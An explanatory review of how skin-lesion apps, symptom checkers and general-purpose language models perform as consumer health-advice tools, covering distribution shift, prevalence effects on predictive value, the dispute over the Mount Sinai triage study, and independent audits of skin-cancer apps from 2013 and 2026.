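# Skin-lesion and symptom-checker apps as evidence on how AI health advice performs in real use

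## How the apps work and why accuracy can change after release

Skin-lesion apps and symptom checkers are consumer software that helps people decide whether to see a doctor. A skin-lesion app uses a smartphone photograph of a mole or other mark to estimate the risk that it is cancer. A symptom checker, which may be an app or a website, takes a person's symptoms and returns possible conditions, advice on how urgently to seek care, or both. The public has used both kinds for more than a decade. Ada, a symptom checker launched in 2016, had 11 million users who had completed 23 million assessments by the time of *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker*, a study set in an emergency department. People now also put health questions to general-purpose large language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT.

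Developers measure a tool's accuracy before release on a validation set, a collection of cases whose correct answers they already know. The tool's accuracy may be different when a person photographs a mole at home, depending on how it works and how that person and photograph differ from those in the set.

### From a photograph to a risk category

Early skin-lesion apps approximated a checklist that doctors use for melanoma, the skin cancer that causes most skin-cancer deaths. The checklist covers asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. According to *e-Health Tools for Targeting and Improving Melanoma Screening*, the software analysed the picture, and the user typed in what a single picture cannot show, such as whether the mole had changed. One app, MelApp, compared the photograph with a database of lesion images.

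Newer apps use a neural network, a program whose weights developers set by training it on thousands of labelled photographs. If the user's picture is too poor to analyse, the app returns no result, and researchers call the picture an unevaluable image. Otherwise the network reduces the picture to a list of numbers (an embedding) that summarises its visual features, and a final layer converts those numbers into a score for each possible class. Cut-offs on the score then determine the category shown to the user. SkinVision, an app from a company in Amsterdam, has used three categories. *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults* (Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues, 2020) lists their wording as "Not much to worry about" for low risk, "Some chaotic growth" for moderate risk and "Abnormal growth" for high risk. The low-risk result comes with advice to monitor the lesion,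 and the other two come with advice to consult a doctor, as soon as possible if the risk is high.

Some tools combine the picture with questions. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, describe a network from Google that takes one to six photographs and 25 items of background, such as age, itching or a history of psoriasis, and returns probabilities over 419 skin conditions. It averages the embeddings of the photographs into one list, E, and turns the answers into a second list, m. It then computes

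α(m) ∘ E + β(m)

where ∘ means multiplication number by number, and training sets the functions α and β. The answers thus stretch and shift the visual features before the network classifies them. During training the developers replaced a quarter of the answers, at random, with "unknown", so that the network would tolerate gaps.

People may also review an app's ratings. When a Dutch health insurer offered SkinVision free to 2.2 million adults in 2019, a panel of dermatologists reviewed photographs remotely. Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues (2023), in *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection*, counted 64,128 assessments. The app's neural network rated 71.7% low risk and 23.5% high risk, and 4.8% failed. The dermatologists moved 1,277 low-risk images up to high risk and 5,098 high-risk images down. Because of these changes, the accuracy of the service has to be measured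 separately from the accuracy of the network.

### From answers to ranked conditions and advice

Symptom checkers look similar to users. *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy in symptom-based health checkers* describes three steps: the user enters the main symptoms, answers related questions, and receives possible diagnoses and triage advice. Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care, from self-care at home to an ambulance. The software behind these steps comes in two quite different designs.

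Rule-based checkers encode what clinicians would do. Naved and Luo (2024), in *Contrasting rule and machine learning based digital self triage systems*, trace many of the checkers on American hospital websites to the Schmitt–Thompson protocols, the written rules that 95% of US nurse call centres use. One product takes the user through a list of such rules in order, and the first one the user cannot rule out determines the advice. Anyone who doubts a result can look up the rule that produced it.

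Probabilistic checkers work from a network of diseases and symptoms with numbers attached to the links. Ada's is a Bayesian network, a structure for revising probabilities as evidence arrives. Epidemiological data set the probability of each disease before the user has answered anything, each answer revises the probabilities, and the software picks its next question in the light of everything entered so far. *A light-weight symptom checker and its methodological validation* sets out a simpler loop of the same family:

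1. Experts give every disease and symptom a starting confidence value.
2. The program asks about the symptom with the highest current value.
3. "Yes" raises the diseases linked to that symptom, "no" lowers them, and "not sure" leaves them alone.
4. The program removes that symptom, updates the remaining ones and goes back to step 2. It stops when the highest remaining value is too low.

Asking about the highest-confidence symptom is simple, but that symptom is not always the most informative one. Ada instead uses information theory to choose which symptom to ask about.

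At the end of an assessment, Ada shows the user one to five conditions and a recommended urgency. Other checkers give a frequency for each condition, for instance that seven in ten people with these symptoms turned out to have it. The urgency scales also differ. Infermedica, which supplies software for other companies' products, has five levels: self-care, a consultation, a consultation within 24 hours, emergency care and an ambulance. Of the 22 checkers in *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, five could distinguish only emergency from non-emergency care. These five could not recommend staying at home, so a score that pools them with the others partly reflects differences in their urgency scales.

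### What a general-purpose model does differently

With a general-purpose model, the user describes the problem in their own words, perhaps attaching a photograph, and the model generates a reply piece by piece from patterns learned in training. It may ask a follow-up question or answer at once, and no fixed list of questions ensures that the conversation covers chest pain or pregnancy. The model has no separate table of diseases with stated probabilities that an outsider could inspect, and its advice need not fall into set categories unless someone imposes a format. Much of what a symptom checker's designer decides in advance, especially which facts come up, depends here on what the user thinks to mention.

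People benefit from being able to explain themselves, and the model can rephrase a question they did not understand. The drawbacks Naved and Luo identify are hallucination (fluent but false statements), inconsistent responses and the difficulty of finding out why a model gave a particular answer. Extra information does not reliably help either. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) gave three recent models photographs that patients had taken of their own skin. Two of the three did worse when the researchers added structured background about the patient. Google's dermatology network, by contrast, had been trained specifically to weigh such background against a picture.

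### How researchers score the tools

Four quantities matter for a tool that either flags a case or clears it. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the tool flags. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that it clears. Prevalence is the share of cases in a group that have the condition. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the condition. A worried user needs this last number because they already have the app's result and want to know how likely it is that they have the condition.

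Lowering an app's cut-off for raising an alarm increases sensitivity but reduces specificity, so a sensitivity figure is of little use without the matching specificity. In one study that Freeman and colleagues reviewed, counting SkinVision's moderate-risk results as alarms along with the high-risk ones raised sensitivity by 17 to 57 percentage points and lowered specificity by 11 to 45 points, depending on the app version and the lesions.

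All four quantities depend on a reference standard, the diagnosis or judgement against which researchers score the tool. For a skin lesion, the best standard is a biopsy, or follow-up over time if the lesion has not been removed. Some studies use a dermatologist's opinion instead, which shows whether the tool agrees with the dermatologist but not whether either is right. The choice of standard can change the results greatly. *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* (Jahn, Navarini and colleagues, 2022) tested SkinVision on 1,204 pigmented lesions in a Swiss hospital. Scored against biopsies, which were available for only 61 lesions, the app had a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 60%. Scored against the combined judgement of dermatologists and two professional imaging systems, it had a sensitivity of 41% and a specificity of 83%. Part of the reason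 is probably that the biopsied lesions were the suspicious-looking ones, so the harmless moles among them were unusually hard to recognise as harmless.

Triage advice has more than two levels, so it can err in two directions. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the case needs, and over-triage means advising more. *A Symptom-Checker for Adult Patients Visiting an Interdisciplinary Emergency Care Center* (Meer, Rahm and colleagues, 2024) treats under-triage as a potential hazard and over-triage as inefficiency. A single accuracy percentage doesn't show which error a tool tends to make. The reference standard for triage is also weaker than in dermatology. No laboratory test shows how urgent a case was, clinicians disagree about the same patient, and a medical record shows where someone went but not whether that was the right place. Naved and Luo conclude that triage has no gold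 standard.

### Five ways in which the cases can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a tool was built or tested on and the cases it is used on. Overfitting is a separate problem, in which a model has fitted chance features of its training data and would do worse even on new cases of the same kind. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, sort shifts by whether the change is in the patients, how common the disease is, how it appears in the body, how the image is made, or how it is labelled. The categories below partly follow theirs, with examples from skin apps and symptom checkers.

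A user may take a blurrier photograph of a mole than a clinician would. Navarini and Pouly (2026), in *Picking the Right Image to Classify*, list lighting, angle, distance, focus and framing as things that vary between training and use. Using cases with several photographs each, they calculated how much accuracy would rise if someone always picked a photograph that the model classified correctly, where one existed. A standard accuracy score would rise by about 20 percentage points, averaged over six datasets and nine models. This is an upper limit, because picking perfectly requires knowing the diagnosis. The best practical rule was to use the photograph on which the model was most confident, but this recovered only a small part of the gain on clinical datasets.

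Rikhye and colleagues found that this caused less trouble. Their network's top three guesses included the correct condition in 73.6% of cases with clinic photographs and 70.7% of cases with patients' own photographs. This comparison slightly understates the gap, because the cases with patients' photographs seem to have been easier. Dermatologists scored 87.3% on those cases and 78.7% on the clinic cases. Where all three reference dermatologists agreed, the network scored 72% with patients' photographs and 82% with clinic photographs.

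The share of lesions that are malignant or premalignant varies with the group being checked. In one Dutch study of SkinVision, in a dermatology department, it was 32% of the analysed lesions; in another, among visitors to a national skin cancer day, it was 8%. It will usually be lower still among the general public, who photograph whatever worries them.

**Accuracy can change when the mix of easy and hard cases changes.** The original SkinVision had a sensitivity of 73% for melanoma in a study restricted to pigmented lesions, but a sensitivity of 26% in a study that included unpigmented lesions and counted other skin cancers and precancers as targets. Selecting lesions by biopsy also changes the mix. Castro and colleagues note that doctors biopsy a lesion only if it already looks suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy-proven labels leaves out most of the ordinary moles that an app will be used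 on.

The mix of diseases also affects accuracy. Google's network was trained on many cases of acne, eczema and psoriasis, while the Stanford cases included more skin infections. When the researchers resampled the Stanford cases to match the training mix, accuracy rose by 10.0 points on clinic photographs and 8.4 points on patients' photographs, with no change to the network.

An app's accuracy can change when its users differ from the people in its training images. Public collections of skin images come mostly from light-skinned patients. *CAMEO* (2026) tested whether new images fell within the range of one such collection, HAM10000. About 93% of a control set did, compared with only 63% of 100 images of dark skin. This is a warning sign that a model trained on the collection may misdiagnose dark skin, but it doesn't show that the model does.

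Populations that differ in skin tone often differ in their diseases too. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two effects in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*. When a network trained on skin cancer was tested on mostly unfamiliar conditions, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) fell from 0.62 to 0.21. On comparable diagnoses, the gap between skin tones was 0.10 to 0.18 across four models, in no consistent direction. The skin-tone groups had only 55 to 77 test images each, and the two tests used different sets of classes, so the finding that disease had a larger effect than skin tone is more trustworthy than the size of either effect.

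**The link between input and diagnosis can change.** Fever and a dry cough suggested different conditions in the spring of 2020 than in 2019. A symptom checker still using its 2019 probabilities would have suggested influenza and left out COVID-19, which was not in its knowledge base. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* calls this concept drift and also uses an example from COVID-19, involving models that forecast hospital occupancy. A change in how doctors define a diagnosis has a similar effect.

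These changes need different remedies. If only prevalence has changed, developers who know the new prevalence can reweight the model's outputs. Rikhye and colleagues gained 4 points on clinic photographs and 8 on patients' photographs by recalibrating their network's scores to the Stanford mix, and about 13 on both by adding Stanford cases of conditions that were rare in its training data. Castro and colleagues see no way to correct for a change in labelling, or in how a disease appears, without strong assumptions about what changed. Releasing a new version helps only if someone tests that version, and the studies that Freeman and colleagues reviewed often did not report which version they had used.

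These shifts are different from a user's error in acting on the output. A user who takes a blurred photograph lowers the tool's measured accuracy, because the photograph affects the answer. A user who is correctly told to "consult a doctor" but waits six months may still come to harm, and sensitivity figures do not reflect that harm. Freeman and colleagues expect people's reactions, especially to a moderate-risk result, to vary with how cautious they are, and predicting those reactions requires research on behaviour, separate from research on accuracy.

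### The same accuracy at three prevalences

Prevalence alone can turn a useful alarm into a nearly uninformative one. Take a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 78%, which Freeman and colleagues report for SkinVision's detection of cancers and precancers when users' answers to a short questionnaire supplemented the photograph, and hold both fixed. With prevalence p, the positive predictive value is

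0.80 × p / (0.80 × p + 0.22 × (1 − p))

where 0.22 is the share of harmless lesions that the app flags by mistake. "Cancers" here includes precancers.

| Per 1,000 lesions | Prevalence 32% | Prevalence 3% | Prevalence 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 320 | 30 | 5 |
| Cancers flagged | 256 | 24 | 4 |
| Cancers missed | 64 | 6 | 1 |
| False alarms | about 150 | about 213 | about 219 |
| Positive predictive value | about 63% | about 10% | about 2% |

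The first column matches the clinic study that produced the 80% and 78%. A flagged lesion there is more likely than not to be a cancer or precancer. At 3% prevalence, nine in ten alarms are false, and the app wrongly reassures six people with cancer. At 0.5%, about 223 people get an alarm, and four of them have cancer. Reassurance becomes safer as prevalence falls, with the share of cleared lesions that are cancers dropping from about 11% to 0.8% and then to 0.1%. Most of that safety would exist without the app because the disease is rare.

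Raising specificity improves the predictive value more than raising sensitivity does, because nearly all the lesions are harmless. Smak Gregoor and colleagues note that even a specificity of 90% would leave a low predictive value in the general population. It would raise the predictive value to about 20% in the table's 3% column and about 4% in the 0.5% column.

Real results are close to this calculation. Jahn and colleagues found six melanomas among their 1,204 lesions, a prevalence of 0.5%. The app flagged 224 lesions, including five of the six melanomas, so about 2% of the flagged lesions were melanomas. Only 61 lesions were biopsied, so a few melanomas may have gone unnoticed among the rest. In the Dutch insurance programme, the network rated 23.5% of assessments high risk, which is roughly the rate to expect if hardly any of the lesions were cancers and the app wrongly flagged a little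 over a fifth of the harmless ones.

### Why sensitivity and specificity seldom stay fixed

The table assumes that sensitivity and specificity are stable, but they can change when the makeup of the sick or healthy group changes. Sensitivity is calculated only among the sick and specificity only among the healthy, so a change in the relative size of the two groups should not by itself affect either measure. Introductory texts encourage the assumption of stability. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, for example, advises readers to treat both measures as inherently stable and mentions only in a parenthesis that they can vary with prevalence.

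*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) uses a simulation to show why a test's accuracy can change with the population. In the simulation, disease is a matter of degree, people above a threshold count as sick, and the test measures the degree with some error. The test often misclassifies people near the threshold but rarely those far from it, so its accuracy depends on how many people are near the threshold. If the whole population becomes healthier, a larger share of the sick are only just above the threshold and a larger share of the healthy are far below it. Sensitivity therefore falls and specificity rises, by as much as 30% across the simulated range.

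How researchers recruit participants also affects measured accuracy. In the simulation, with prevalence held at 20%, sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95% when the sick and the healthy belonged to a single continuous population. The figures were 98% and 99% when they formed two well-separated groups, as in a study that recruits patients from a hospital and healthy controls from elsewhere. One of the nine skin-app studies that Freeman and colleagues reviewed had a similar bias because it used archived images and excluded lesions that were difficult to diagnose.

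The size of the effect varies in practice. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about a third showed a statistically significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. For skin apps, the direction is also less certain than in the simulation. Melanomas among the public should include more thin, early ones that look like ordinary moles, which lowers sensitivity. The melanoma that SkinVision missed in the Swiss study was 0.9 mm thick and at an early stage. Harmless lesions among the public include many plain moles, which raise specificity because they are easy to classify as harmless. They also include warts, scars, psoriasis and inflamed hair follicles, which lower specificity because an app trained on moles may have had no examples of them.

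Suppose, for illustration, that sensitivity fell to 60% and specificity rose to 90% among users with a cancer prevalence of 3%. Per 1,000 lesions, the app would raise 97 false alarms instead of 213, and its positive predictive value would improve from 10% to about 16%, but it would miss 12 cancers instead of 6.

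## Three readings of the evidence

A tool's measured accuracy can change with the cases it is tested on, so people can look at the same test results and disagree about how well the tool works at home. Researchers, doctors and companies have argued for three conclusions. Some hold that the tools are less accurate in real use than in tests before release. Others reply that many of the tests behind that claim are themselves unlike real use. Still others object to judging the tools against a doctor at all, because many users would otherwise have had no medical advice. Several of the people named below accept parts of more than one position.

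### Accuracy shown before release does not survive real use

Freeman and colleagues base their argument about skin-lesion apps mainly on how researchers ran the studies. Clinicians or researchers, never users, took the photographs, and in most of the studies clinicians also chose the lesions. Most studies excluded unevaluable images. The reviewers expect the apps to perform worse when members of the public use them, because they will take poorer pictures of a wider range of marks. They also worry that an app will wrongly reassure some people who then never see a doctor, and a study that recruits patients in a clinic cannot include these people.

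To address these complaints, they would like to see a study in which people use their own phones on lesions that worry them, researchers count every failed photograph, and a biopsy or later follow-up settles each diagnosis. Someone other than the manufacturer would also need to check the results. At the time of the review, European rules did not always require an outside inspection before such apps could carry the CE mark, which allows a product to be sold in Europe.

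Freeman and colleagues had no studies of ordinary users to review, so they were making a prediction. It is well founded for image quality and for the missing photographs, which probably made the apps look better than they were. It is less certain for the mix of lesions, which can raise or lower measured accuracy. Skin Analytics endorsed the review's criticism in its *Response*, but the company is an interested party. It sells its software to health providers, not consumers, so a finding against consumer apps does not hurt its business.

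The corresponding argument about general-purpose models rests on an experiment with people. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave members of the public written cases and found that the models did much better alone than people did using them. The researchers conclude that medical knowledge was not the main obstacle. A user has to know which symptoms are worth mentioning and then recognise the right suggestion among several. Doctors deal with the first problem by interviewing the patient. Exam questions avoid both problems because they supply the relevant facts and only the model's own answer is graded.

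Developers sometimes try to fill this gap by having a second language model play the patient. When Bean and colleagues did this, the simulated patients did better than the real participants and predicted their results poorly. A likely reason, given by Helen Salisbury in BMJ Future Health (2026), is that real patients don't know which details are relevant, so they leave out important symptoms and add distracting details. Bean and colleagues therefore want developers to test with a diverse group of real users before release.

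Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), a group at the Mount Sinai health system in New York, reached a similar conclusion without involving any users. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, they tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026, on vignettes (written patient cases with an agreed correct answer). They regard such vignettes as a best case because the information is complete, organised and clear. If the product under-triages emergencies even then, they argue, it is unlikely to do better when a frightened person leaves something out.

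A reviewer of the paper objected that people in a true emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than consult a chatbot. The authors replied that the product is available at all hours and does not turn urgent cases away, and that OpenAI's own health benchmark tests emergency referral. They added that even rare failures can harm many people when a product has millions of users.

Bean and colleagues call their results a lower bound on performance, because newer models will probably score higher. Ramaswamy and colleagues instead expect real results to be worse than theirs. They call their error rate a probable lower bound, because real users will supply worse information. Both could be right, since better models and worse user information can both affect accuracy. Accuracy in real use depends on which effect is larger, and neither study measured that.

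People who share this view give the public different advice. Sumant Ranji, a patient-safety specialist at the University of California, San Francisco, who reviewed both studies, says in *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage* that patients should not, for now, use publicly available models for diagnosis or triage. The Mount Sinai researchers do not think people should abandon AI health tools, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), but they say anyone with worsening or alarming symptoms should seek care directly. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that there is a real need for such tools because access to care is limited.

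### Many tests are as unlike real use as the validation sets

If tests must resemble real use, so must the critics' own tests. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that the Mount Sinai study did not meet this standard. Its instructions required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four lettered options, to rely only on the information in the message and to answer even where it would normally ask a question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that no competent clinician would triage a patient from one message with no follow-up.

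They then showed that the format could matter. On an asthma case, some models recommended emergency care when they could answer in their own words, but often chose a less urgent option when they had to pick a letter. A failure rate from a forced-choice test therefore depends on both the model and the format, and the authors see no sound way to apply it to a product that people use differently.

They also dispute that a tidy vignette is a best case. Whoever wrote it has already decided which facts matter, which is a large part of triage. Real patients leave things out, describe sensations oddly or dwell on the wrong symptom, but a model can ask them to explain. Because several things change at once between the test and real use, the authors say nobody can tell from the test alone whether under-triage would become more or less common.

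Fraile Navarro and colleagues write that their results probably understate real-world capability because real conversations run over several messages, though they do not claim that the models do better with real consumers. Their own argument does not support the conclusion about capability. Participants in Bean and colleagues' experiment could send as many messages as they liked and still did worse than the models alone. A longer conversation lets a model ask for a missing fact, but the user still has to answer well and act on the reply.

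Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not observe real use either. They had language models write the patient-style messages, sent each message on its own, and did not have access to ChatGPT Health. They acknowledge these limits and declare no competing interests. Their evidence is enough to cast doubt on a particular failure rate, but not to establish the correct one.

Two of the Mount Sinai paper's three reviewers had raised similar objections before publication. One said nobody had checked whether the vignettes resembled what consumers write, and the other suggested letting the model answer freely. The journal's editors asked for data on actual use, but the authors had none. They instead described the study as a stress test and conceded that forced choice might miss the hedged advice an open conversation would produce.

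OpenAI, which has a commercial interest, goes further than the three academics. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study was misleading about how the product performs in the real world. Karan Singhal, who leads its health AI team, said in Axios' *The era of Doctor AI is already here* (2026) that the company's latest models refer nearly all emergencies correctly. OpenAI also told Medical Economics that only a limited number of people had access to ChatGPT Health and that it was still improving the product's safety before a wider release.

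Pulse Today reports a further defence, that OpenAI continuously updates the model. These updates are a fair reason not to treat an old failure rate as current, but they make favourable results out of date just as quickly. OpenAI is better placed than its critics to settle part of the dispute, because it already analyses anonymised ChatGPT messages for its public reports. It could use those messages to show how often people describe an emergency and what the model tells them.

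An unrealistic test can overstate or understate performance. Tests of skin apps probably made them look too accurate by using good photographs and leaving out failures, whereas forcing a language model to choose an answer can make it look less careful than it is. Anyone who dismisses a result because the test was unrealistic still has to explain whether the test made performance look better or worse.

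### The fair comparison is with what people would otherwise do

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at UCSF, told Axios that the status quo is dangerous and that the question is what someone would have done without the tool. Many people who ask chatbots about their health cannot reach a doctor when they need an answer, and would otherwise search the web, guess or wait. A tool that is worse than a doctor may still be better than any of those. Researchers therefore cannot conclude from a tool's failure rate that it does harm until they measure how often the alternatives fail.

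This position doesn't require the tools to be very accurate. For The Washington Post's *Doctor warns ChatGPT's medical advice swings from 'perfect 10' to 'scary'*, Wachter graded real health conversations that users had made public, and his grades varied as widely as the title suggests. Wachter has a stake in the subject because he wrote a book on how AI is transforming healthcare. Ashish Jha, a former White House COVID-19 coordinator, told Axios that language models were not ready to diagnose illness. But he considered them far better than Google, and thought it absurd to demand that they match a physician when they are so much more convenient.

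Rowe (2026), in *We hold AI health advice to a standard we've never applied*, a post on a personal blog, observes that for many patients the real alternative to AI advice is a six-month waiting list. He cites a survey finding that one in five people who used AI for health advice had decided against seeing a professional because of what the chatbot said. Rowe takes this as a reason to improve the chatbots' guidance, since warnings will not stop people from using it. But the finding also weakens his comparison with a waiting list, because some of those people could presumably have seen a professional instead of relying on the chatbot.

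Developers, who have more at stake, make the same case. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) stresses that most health conversations in ChatGPT happen outside clinic hours and that many messages come from places far from a hospital. OpenAI's *Keeping patients first* repeats the point. The company counts clinic hours as 8am to 5pm, well under half the day, so it is not surprising that most conversations fall outside them. The figure also doesn't show how many of these people could safely have waited until morning. *AI as a Healthcare Ally* also asks the US Food and Drug Administration for rules that would make it easier to bring consumer AI medical devices to market, and argues that evidence on every possible disease is neither feasible nor necessary.

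SkinVision's maker answered the review by Freeman and colleagues in similar terms. In MobiHealthNews' *Skin cancer detection apps 'cannot be relied on' for an accurate diagnosis*, the company said it had helped find more than 40,000 skin cancers and that this proved the benefits outweighed the risks. The number cannot prove that, because it leaves out the cancers the app missed, and doctors might have found many of the 40,000 without it.

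CZ, the insurer behind the free SkinVision programme in the Netherlands, acted in keeping with this view, though it pays for dermatology and so also has a financial interest in how people use it. Smak Gregoor and colleagues used the programme to compare skin-care claims, matching each app user with three clients of similar age, sex, health and social position who had not used the app. But people who open a skin app usually have a mark that worries them, while many of the matched clients may have had none, so the difference in claims may partly reflect that worry.

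For general-purpose models, the experiment by Bean and colleagues includes the comparison that Wachter and Jha ask for. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a web search or their own knowledge. People with a language model judged urgency no better than this group and were worse at naming a relevant condition. That counts against Jha's claim about Google, at least for the models of 2024 and the common conditions in the test. The result is weaker evidence about people with rare illnesses or about later models that ask better questions.

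A full comparison would also have to include harms to other people. Freeman and colleagues warn that false alarms take up appointments with GPs and dermatologists. A tool that helps its own users on balance could still lengthen the waiting times that led them to use it.

### The questions in dispute

Five questions separate these positions, and different evidence bears on each.

1. **Does accuracy fall in users' hands?** Freeman and colleagues predict that it does for skin apps, and Bean and colleagues observed it with language models. Fraile Navarro and colleagues think the direction remains unknown for the products people use now. The most direct test gives the same cases to a tool alone and to ordinary people using it.

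2. **Does it fall more for people with darker skin?** The shortage of dark skin in training images is a reason to expect so, but differences in disease between the groups can create a gap or hide one. The problem may also differ between photographs and text: Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of a patient's stated race on triage, though their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a harmful one. Anyone who compares the tools with the alternatives must also ask how well doctors and web searches serve the same people.

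3. **Do people follow wrong advice?** False reassurance does the most damage when the user believes it. Researchers call this over-reliance, meaning that someone follows a tool's advice when it is wrong. Bean and colleagues found that participants often failed to take up correct suggestions, so users may ignore some bad ones too. On the other side, a reviewer of the Mount Sinai paper cited a study in which people were equally likely to pursue a language model's medical advice whatever its quality.

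4. **Does the test create the failure?** This is the main disagreement between the Mount Sinai group and its critics. Researchers can investigate it by changing one feature of a test at a time, such as the forced choice, while keeping the medical facts the same. Only observation of real conversations can then show how often the failure occurs in use.

5. **Do findings on narrow apps apply to far more capable models?** A skin app that cannot recognise a rare cancer has a limitation that a better model may not share. A user who photographs the wrong mole, or doesn't mention chest pain, can mislead either kind of tool, although a general-purpose model can at least ask. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but leave open whether the people using them will do better too.

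## Skin-lesion apps tested outside their developers' data

Researchers have tested consumer skin apps on photographs from other clinics since at least 2013, and the results still vary widely from app to app. The most recent test appeared in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* on 1 December 2026. Murad Alam, a dermatologist at Northwestern University in Chicago, and colleagues tested ten apps, and none met both of the study's targets, which were to flag at least 90% of cancers and precancers and to clear at least 80% of harmless lesions.

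### Ten apps and 193 patients

Alam and colleagues found the apps much as a worried person would, by searching Apple's and Google's stores for terms related to skin cancer. International Business Times' *AI Skin Cancer Apps Fail Accuracy Test* (2026) reports that 16 apps qualified, six of which were no longer available by April 2026. The team uploaded photographs of 193 patients from Northwestern Medicine and from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Specialists had examined biopsy tissue from every lesion and found 110 benign lesions and 83 cancers or precancers, including 20 melanomas. The US National Cancer Institute funded the study.

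In *Приложения с искусственным интеллектом плохо распознали рак кожи*, a news item on the Russian science site N + 1, Гоменюк (2026) reports that the apps flagged between 35 and 80 of the 83 cancers and precancers (a sensitivity of 42.2% to 96.4%) and cleared between none and 88 of the 110 harmless lesions (a specificity of 0% to 80%). Two apps reached the 90% sensitivity target, but only because they flagged nearly every photograph. One app reached the target for harmless lesions. Of the 20 melanomas, one app missed all of them and two apps caught them all.

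The two perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because neither app had a specificity above 15%. A program that flagged 85% of photographs at random would have a specificity of 15%, and it would catch 17 of the 20 melanomas on average. It would catch all 20 about one time in 26.

The app with a specificity of 0% seems to have done worse than guessing. It classified none of the 110 harmless lesions as harmless, and it missed at least three of the 83 cancers and precancers, since no app flagged more than 80. That conclusion would not hold if the researchers counted photographs without a result as errors, because some of the app's errors would then be missing results rather than false alarms.

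Twenty melanomas are also too few for a precise estimate of sensitivity. By the usual exact 95% confidence interval, an app that misses all 20 could have a true sensitivity of up to 17%, which is still plainly unsafe for melanoma. An app that catches all 20 could have a true sensitivity as low as 83%, which would mean missing about one melanoma in six.

Because the researchers did not name the apps, users cannot look up their own, and the results describe the market more than any single app. Angela Lamb, a dermatologist who had no part in the study, advised people not to use these apps to diagnose a lesion or to decide which ones matter. She asked viewers in ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026) to imagine checking ten spots and having the app identify all ten as skin cancer. That result would not help them decide which spot to show a doctor.

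### Better photographs and harder moles than at home

Trained clinic staff took the photographs, probably in better conditions than people have at home, and the researchers expect that real-world results could be worse. How much worse is uncertain. Google's dermatology network did only about three percentage points worse on patients' own photographs than on clinic ones, but its developers had built it to accept photographs from patients. Nobody knows whether the ten apps handle blur and poor light as well as Google's network does.

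The choice of harmless lesions probably had the opposite effect. A doctor had thought each of the 110 benign lesions worth a biopsy, so these lesions looked more like cancer than most moles do. In *Validation of a Market-Approved Artificial Intelligence Mobile Health App*, Sangers, Reeder and colleagues (2022) measured how much this matters for SkinVision. They photographed 418 suspicious lesions and 367 plainly benign controls. The app cleared 80.1% of the controls, but only 45.5% of the suspicious lesions that turned out to be harmless. Both groups were photographed the same way and assessed by the same app, so most of the 35-point difference must come from the lesions.

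An app that had moderately poor specificity in the 2026 audit might therefore do tolerably well on the ordinary moles that people mostly photograph. This does little to excuse the apps with the lowest specificity, because SkinVision cleared almost half of the suspicious-looking harmless lesions, while the two apps with perfect melanoma scores cleared at most 15%.

Selection by biopsy also affects the apps' measured sensitivity, this time in their favour. A doctor had already found every cancer in the audit suspicious enough to test. The sample therefore excluded cancers that both patient and doctor had overlooked, for which a second opinion from an app would be most valuable. If those cancers are harder to recognise in a photograph, as seems likely, the apps would catch a smaller share of all cancers at home than in the audit.

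Of the 83 cancers and precancers, 63 were not melanomas, so an app could miss every melanoma and still have an overall sensitivity of 76% if it flagged all the others. Skin carcinomas and their precursors are far more common than melanoma and usually less dangerous, so a good overall figure can also hide a failure to detect the disease people fear most.

Two other features of the audit limit how far its results apply to the public. Patients with darker skin were underrepresented, so the apps' accuracy for them is largely unknown. Also, 43% of the lesions were cancers or precancers, a far higher share than among the marks people photograph at home. At that lower share, most alarms are false even when an app has good specificity, as the calculation at three prevalences showed.

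### A similar spread in 2013

Thirteen years earlier, Joel Wolf and colleagues had run a test with much the same design. They uploaded 188 photographs of pigmented lesions from an academic dermatology department to four apps. Of the lesions, 60 were melanomas and 128 were benign. Clinicians had photographed each lesion before removing it as part of routine care, and a pathologist had made every diagnosis. Across the apps, sensitivity ranged from 6.8% to 98.1% and specificity from 30.4% to 93.7%. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Consumer smartphone apps not accurate for melanoma detection*, three of the four apps rated 30% or more of the melanomas as unconcerning.

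The app with a sensitivity of 98.1% sent the photograph to a dermatologist rather than relying on software. Most of the services used algorithms, often returning a verdict in less than a minute, as Harmon describes in *Skin-Cancer Spotting Apps Miss Their Marks*. The early evidence for a good skin app therefore showed that a doctor can recognise most melanomas in a photograph, though with many false alarms.

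The range of results did not narrow between 2013 and 2026, even though image recognition improved greatly. An audit of this kind samples whatever the stores offer, which can include poor apps alongside good ones. The wide range is mainly evidence that developers can sell a skin app without first showing that it works, not a measure of how well the best available software could do.

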